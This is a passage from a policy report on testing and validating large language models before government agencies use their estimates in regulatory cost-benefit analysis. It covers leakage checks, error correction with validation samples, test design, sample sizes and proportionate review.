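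OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires specialists who had no part in the work to review influential scientific information before an agency publishes it, and calls for more rigorous review of novel methods. The bulletin covers "formal analytic models" used in a regulatory impact analysis but not the analysis document itself, which other parts of government already review. It's unclear whether a chatbot's answer would count as coming from such a model. An agency that had built a forecasting system around a language model would struggle to argue that the bulletin didn't apply, but an official who typed in a question and copied the answer could call the number staff judgement. Nobody can enforce the bulletin in court, so whether it applied would depend on OIRA.

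*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a 2025 White House executive order, calls for agencies' science to be reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty. E&E News' *Implementation of Trump's science executive order prioritizes AI* reports that guidance issued a month later told agencies to explore AI tools for quantifying uncertainty. Agencies need to test such tools before using them, because models' uncertainty ranges were mostly well calibrated in Vivalt's trial forecasts but far too narrow in other tests.

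*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of government analysis. The amount of checking depends on the stakes, how new the method is and how heavily the decision relies on the result. Analysts who use a model that someone else trained should plan how to compare its answers with known correct ones, and should review it regularly because its performance can decline as conditions change. The book doesn't specify acceptable margins of error or the number of test cases. It leaves both to the analyst and the official who requests the work, who agree on the margins at the start.

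*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should treat a model's output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision the model contributed to. Officials should also disclose more when a model supplies substance than when it corrects grammar. They can check a wage figure against a source, but no source contains the number of deaths a new rule will prevent, and the principles include no accuracy test for such forecasts.

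Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that an agency could validate a model's answers to whole policy questions. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, he describes asking ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard, and it recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The EPA sets only one national standard for each pollutant, so no track record can show how often such advice is right, and the agency would still need an ordinary impact analysis. Coglianese thinks an agency could validate a tool for narrow, repeated tasks because it can measure the tool's performance on them. In his view, refusing to use a tool that had proved better than people would almost certainly be unlawful.

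The choice of an ozone standard is one of a kind, but some parts of a cost-benefit estimate recur across many rules, such as how long firms will take to file a new annual report. An agency could test a model on these recurring questions. Ascher's *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* suggests that a model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency has no practicable way to check its accuracy.

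### Leakage and validation samples

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) sets out two requirements for economists who use these models. If a model predicts outcomes, its training data must not overlap with the cases used to test it. If a model replaces a slow or expensive measurement, researchers must still make that measurement on a random sample of cases and use the results to correct the model's errors.

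To test for leakage, researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills introduced in Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word, and 330 even when the prompt told it to ignore anything after the bill's introduction. GPT-4o also predicted whether the House would pass a bill with 91% accuracy. That score is weaker evidence of leakage than the copied text, because the House passed only 7.4% of the bills, so always answering "no" would have been right about 93% of the time.

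Ludwig and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model and testing it on documents published after its weights. They advise against closed models because the developers don't disclose the training data and may keep updating the models. In one study they cite, GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt changed from month to month, unannounced. A regulator that followed this advice couldn't use any of the six models in Vivalt's trial forecasts, which were all closed. An agency can rule out leakage with a closed model by recording its forecasts before the results exist, but it can't stop the developer from changing the model afterwards.

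The correction for measurement errors is simple. An error is the model's estimate minus the measured value, and:

Corrected average = average of the model's estimates for all cases − average error in the validation sample

(The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign, but the text next to it says to subtract, which is right when errors are defined this way.)

Suppose an agency wants to know the average number of hours that firms spend on each of 1,000 existing rules. A model's estimates for these rules average 90 hours. The agency picks 50 of the rules at random and surveys firms about them. For these 50 rules, the model's estimates average 92 hours and the measured average is 130, so the model's estimates are 38 hours too low on average. Adding 38 to 90 gives a corrected average of 128 hours for all 1,000 rules.

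If the model's errors on individual rules have a standard deviation of 60 hours, the corrected average has a standard error of about 60/√50 ≈ 8.5 hours and a 95% range of about 111 to 145 hours, well above the model's original estimate of 90.

The agency could also ignore the model and report the survey average of 130. If the measured hours vary between rules with a standard deviation of 100 hours, that average has a standard error of 14.1 hours, and the agency would have to survey about 139 rules to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The model helps only if its errors vary less than the measured hours do. If the errors had a standard deviation of 120 hours, the corrected average would have a standard error of 17 hours, and the agency would do better without the model.

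Ludwig and colleagues tested a version of this correction for regressions, using samples of 5,000 bills that human experts had sorted by topic. Regressions that used language models' labels often gave badly biased results. Correcting these results with 250 of the human labels removed the bias and gave more precise results than using the 250 labels alone. The correction worked similarly well with 125.

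The correction also makes it harder to get a preferred answer by trying different prompts. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated link between the labels and share returns varied in size and sometimes in direction. If a prompt raises the model's average for all 1,000 rules from 90 to 150 hours, it will raise the average for the 50 surveyed rules in the validation sample by a similar amount, so the corrected average will hardly change.

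The 50 rules have to be a random sample, because the rules that economists choose to study are unusual, as the retrospective studies of official estimates found. If the model underestimates hours by 38 for the kinds of rule that get studied but by only 10 for most others, the true average for all the rules is close to 100, and the correction would overshoot by almost 28 hours.

Correcting a model's average error does not remove its errors on individual rules. Suppose the model estimates that a new rule will take each firm 100 hours a year, and the agency adds the 38 hours by which the model is usually too low, for a total of 138. Errors on individual rules still have a standard deviation of 60 hours. If they follow a normal distribution, a 95% range for this rule runs from about 19 to 257 hours. For 4,000 firms and a wage of $50 an hour, the cost would range from $3.8 million to $51 million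 a year. An official deciding on a single rule therefore needs to know how widely the model's errors vary, as well as their average.

### Designing the test

The agency should first decide what the model will be used for and how large an error it can accept. In the safety example, a forecast of a 25% cut can be 6.5 percentage points too high before the rule's costs exceed its benefits. Writing this limit down before the test prevents anyone from relaxing it after seeing the results.

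The test cases should be past rules whose measured effects became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. For each rule, testers give the model the proposal and the data the agency had at the time, but leave out the agency's own estimate because it could anchor the model's. If the rule predates the cutoff, the model may still reproduce the agency's estimate from its training data, and so could match the agency's accuracy without making an estimate of its own. Testers can separately prompt the model for the agency's estimate and report the rules where it reproduces that estimate apart from the others.

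The testers then fix the model version, the prompts, the number of runs and the method of combining answers. They should develop the prompts on a different set of rules, since prompts tuned on the test cases will look better than they are. Someone independent of the analysts, as the AQuA Book requires, should hold the measured results until the model has answered. If the model is closed, the agency can repeat a few questions every month to detect unannounced changes. The testers should run a new test for each new version of the model.

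Each part of the estimate needs its own score because errors can cancel. In the safety example, 10 workers die each year without the rule, and the rule prevents 25% of those deaths, or 2.5. A model that predicts 8 deaths without the rule and a cut of about 31% also estimates 2.5 deaths avoided, though both inputs are wrong. On the next rule, the two errors might add up. Separate scores also show which parts the agency can use, since a model might estimate hours well and treatment effects badly.

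Costs vary so much between rules that the largest ones would dominate a simple average of dollar errors. The logarithm of the ratio avoids this:

Cost error = ln(estimated cost / measured cost)

If the error is the natural log of the estimated cost divided by the actual cost, an estimate of $12 million for a rule that costs $24 million has an error of −0.69, and an estimate of $48 million has an error of +0.69. The average error shows whether the model tends to estimate too high or too low, and the standard deviation shows how much its errors vary from rule to rule.

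The model's scores mean little without comparisons, such as the agency's own estimate for the same rule, the average effect of similar past rules, and a forecast of no effect. If the model is accurate but no better than the average of similar rules, the agency should use the average, because anyone can check it.

Testers should score the model's ranges on both coverage and width. A standard way to combine the two for an 80% range is the interval score, for which lower is better:

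Interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the range misses the true value

A range's score can be its width plus ten times its distance from the true value, with lower scores being better. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. Suppose a rule cuts deaths by 15%. A range of 10–30% scores 20, and a useless range of 0–100% scores 100. A narrow range of 22–28% misses the true value by 7 points, so it scores 6 + 10 × 7 = 76.

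Half of the test cases should be new rules and half repeals. Suppose the model underestimates the cost of new rules by 20%. It may lean towards regulation, as some models do on contested questions, or it may favour whatever change the prompt proposes. Testing only new rules can't distinguish these explanations. A model that leans towards regulation will underestimate what firms save from a repeal, while a model that favours the proposed change will overestimate it.

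Finally, the testers give the model each case in several equivalent wordings that they chose in advance. For some rules they can also ask what adoption would cost and what repeal would save, as in the inspection example. If the answers differ more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, the agency should average over all the wordings and include the differences in its range. In a separate set of prompts, the testers can add an industry group's figure or the minister's preference to measure how much these details change the estimate.

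### How many rules the test needs

In Vivalt's trial forecasts, GPT-5.1's 80% ranges contained the actual result only 65.3% of the time. An agency would want its test to catch a model like that, but chance can make a good model look bad and a bad model look good. For n independent rules, the standard error of the measured coverage is:

√(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the true coverage

With 20 rules and a true coverage of 80%, the standard error is about 9 points, so a result of 70% would be unsurprising. The table shows how well tests of different sizes distinguish the two kinds of model.

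| Rules in the test | The model fails if this many ranges or fewer contain the truth | Chance of failing a model with 80% coverage | Chance of failing a model with 65% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 3% | 40% |
| 50 | 35 | 6% | 81% |
| 100 | 73 | 6% | 96% |

With 20 rules, most overconfident models would pass. About 50 rules are enough to catch four in five of them.

More questions about each rule help less than more rules, because a model that misjudges an industry will probably get several answers about it wrong. If a test has m rules with k questions each, and the correlation between results for the same rule is ρ, the test is worth about this many independent questions:

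m × k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten questions on each of 20 rules make 200 questions, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only about 36 independent ones.

Showing that a model is better than the agency can take even more rules. With 20 rules, the model would have to be closer to the truth than the agency on at least 15 before luck became an unlikely explanation. If the model is closer on 60% of all rules, which would be a useful improvement, the test would need roughly 190 rules to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

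### Too few measured results

Far fewer than 190 suitable rules exist. The largest retrospective studies covered a few dozen rules each, and their results appeared long before the training cutoffs of current models. If economists eventually measure the effects of one in ten of the roughly 30 major rules that American agencies issue each year, collecting 50 cases would take about 17 years, and the agency would replace its model many times in that period.

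Test cases also become less reliable once a study of the rule is online, because developers may include it in the training data of their next model. Ludwig and colleagues report that researchers now warn against sending test questions to closed models for the same reason, and cite an estimate that 263 benchmarks may have leaked to OpenAI this way. An agency could delay publishing its measured results until it had tested the models it was considering. The delay would have to be short, because under the information-quality rules agencies are expected to publish the data behind an influential analysis.

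Several partial remedies exist, and each tests something slightly different from what a regulator wants to know.

| Remedy | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with results after the cutoff | Treatment effects | Rules differ from trials |
| Surveys of firms soon after a rule starts | Hours and spending | They do not measure benefits, and firms may exaggerate |
| Related outcomes, such as injuries instead of deaths | Treatment effects | The link to the outcome that matters is uncertain |
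| Old rules, with a model trained only on earlier text | Every part | Such models are usually less capable than the ones agencies would use |
| Reworded and reversed questions | Consistency | Consistent answers can still be wrong |
| Forecasts recorded for every new rule | Every part | Results take years |

Surveys of firms are the most practical place to start. Within a year or two of a rule taking effect, they can measure compliance hours, an input for which agencies often have little evidence. Surveying 30 firms for each of 50 rules would take 1,500 interviews, spread over several agencies. An American agency would have to submit the survey to OMB for review. OMB also encourages agencies to reuse data they already hold, which would put no burden on firms. Some firms will overstate their hours because they dislike the rule, so surveyors should ask for time records where they exist.

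The AQuA Book recommends using related data when direct measurements are unavailable, and the safety example shows why this can be necessary. About 10 workers die each year without the rule, but that number would typically vary by about 3 from year to year by chance, so a drop of 2.5 would be impossible to detect after one year. If the same workers suffered 1,000 injuries a year, the number would typically vary by about 32, and a 25% cut would prevent 250 injuries, which is easy to detect. But a rule can reduce minor injuries by 25% and deaths by only 15%. A model that predicted the injuries correctly could still be wrong about the number of deaths prevented, which determines whether the rule is worthwhile.

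Agencies could test models on old retrospective studies without leakage if the models were trained only on text that predates the studies. Ludwig and colleagues list such models among the safe choices for prediction. The results would apply only to the model tested, and accuracy has differed greatly between models. These tests are therefore more useful for comparing prompts or finding which parts of an estimate are hardest to predict than for approving a newer model.

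Recording forecasts for every new rule is the only remedy that eventually tests the whole estimate, and it works for any model, including closed ones. Each record would contain the prompt, model version, outcome, affected group, measurement date and forecast range. The agency's own forecast should go in the same record. If agencies recorded forecasts for 30 rules a year and measured the results of half of them after three years, they would have 50 cases after a little more than six years. Cooperation between countries would shorten the wait.

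Governments would also need to plan measurements in advance. Dunton's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* (2026) reports that the British Treasury has revised its evaluation guidance, which aims to build good evidence into policies from the earliest stages. With data collection already in place, a staggered start like that of the states' sugary-drink limits would provide a test case for models.

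### Matching the test to the use

Few uses of a model need the full test. The AQuA Book's principle of proportionate checking suggests a scale like this one:

| Use of the model | Test beforehand | Check each time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking sums | Plant errors in old spreadsheets and count how many it finds | A person confirms every error it reports |
| Finding published figures | Compare a sample of its answers with the sources | A person opens each source |
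| Suggesting costs that analysts may have missed | Compare its lists with costs that firms later reported | An analyst decides what to include |
| Supplying an input that is unlikely to change the decision | Measure its errors on similar cases | Vary the input by the size of past errors |
| Supplying the number that decides the case | The full test on at least 50 rules, with outside peer review | Publish prompts and answers, and compare with a second method |

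The AQuA Book describes training sessions in which Britain's energy department introduces staff to quality checks using a model with deliberately planted errors. An agency could give the same material to a language model and count both the errors it finds and the correct cells it flags. A false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss, and a missed error leaves the agency no worse off unless staff stop doing their own checks.

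A model may need stricter testing for one part of an estimate than for another. In the safety example, compliance costs would exceed the benefits only if they were more than 35% above the $24 million forecast. If the model has rarely underestimated costs by that much on similar rules, the agency can reasonably use its cost estimate. The treatment effect has less room for error, so a model that supplies it has to pass a stricter test.

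An official could get around this scale by dividing an important number into small inputs. For example, the official could have a model supply the number of firms, the hours per firm and the hourly wage, and argue that none of them alone would change the conclusion. But if each is 12% too low, their product, the total cost, is 32% too low. The agency should therefore test all of the model's inputs together, by setting them to unfavourable but plausible values and checking whether the conclusion changes.

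If no model passes and the decision is close, the agency can gather more evidence. The peer review bulletin suggests asking reviewers to consider value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much further research would improve a decision. Suppose the cut in deaths is equally likely to be 25%, for a net gain of $8.5 million a year, or 15%, for a net loss of $4.5 million. Adopting the rule now has an expected gain of $2 million a year. If a trial revealed the true figure, the agency would adopt the rule only if the cut were 25%, for an expected gain of $4.25 million a year. The trial is therefore worth $2.25 million a year, or about $19 million over ten years at a 3% discount rate, before subtracting its own cost and the cost of delay.

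This calculation depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If an overconfident model put the chance of the 15% cut at 5% instead of 50%, the trial would seem worth only about $1.9 million over the ten years. The agency would probably skip it and adopt a rule that has an even chance of losing money.
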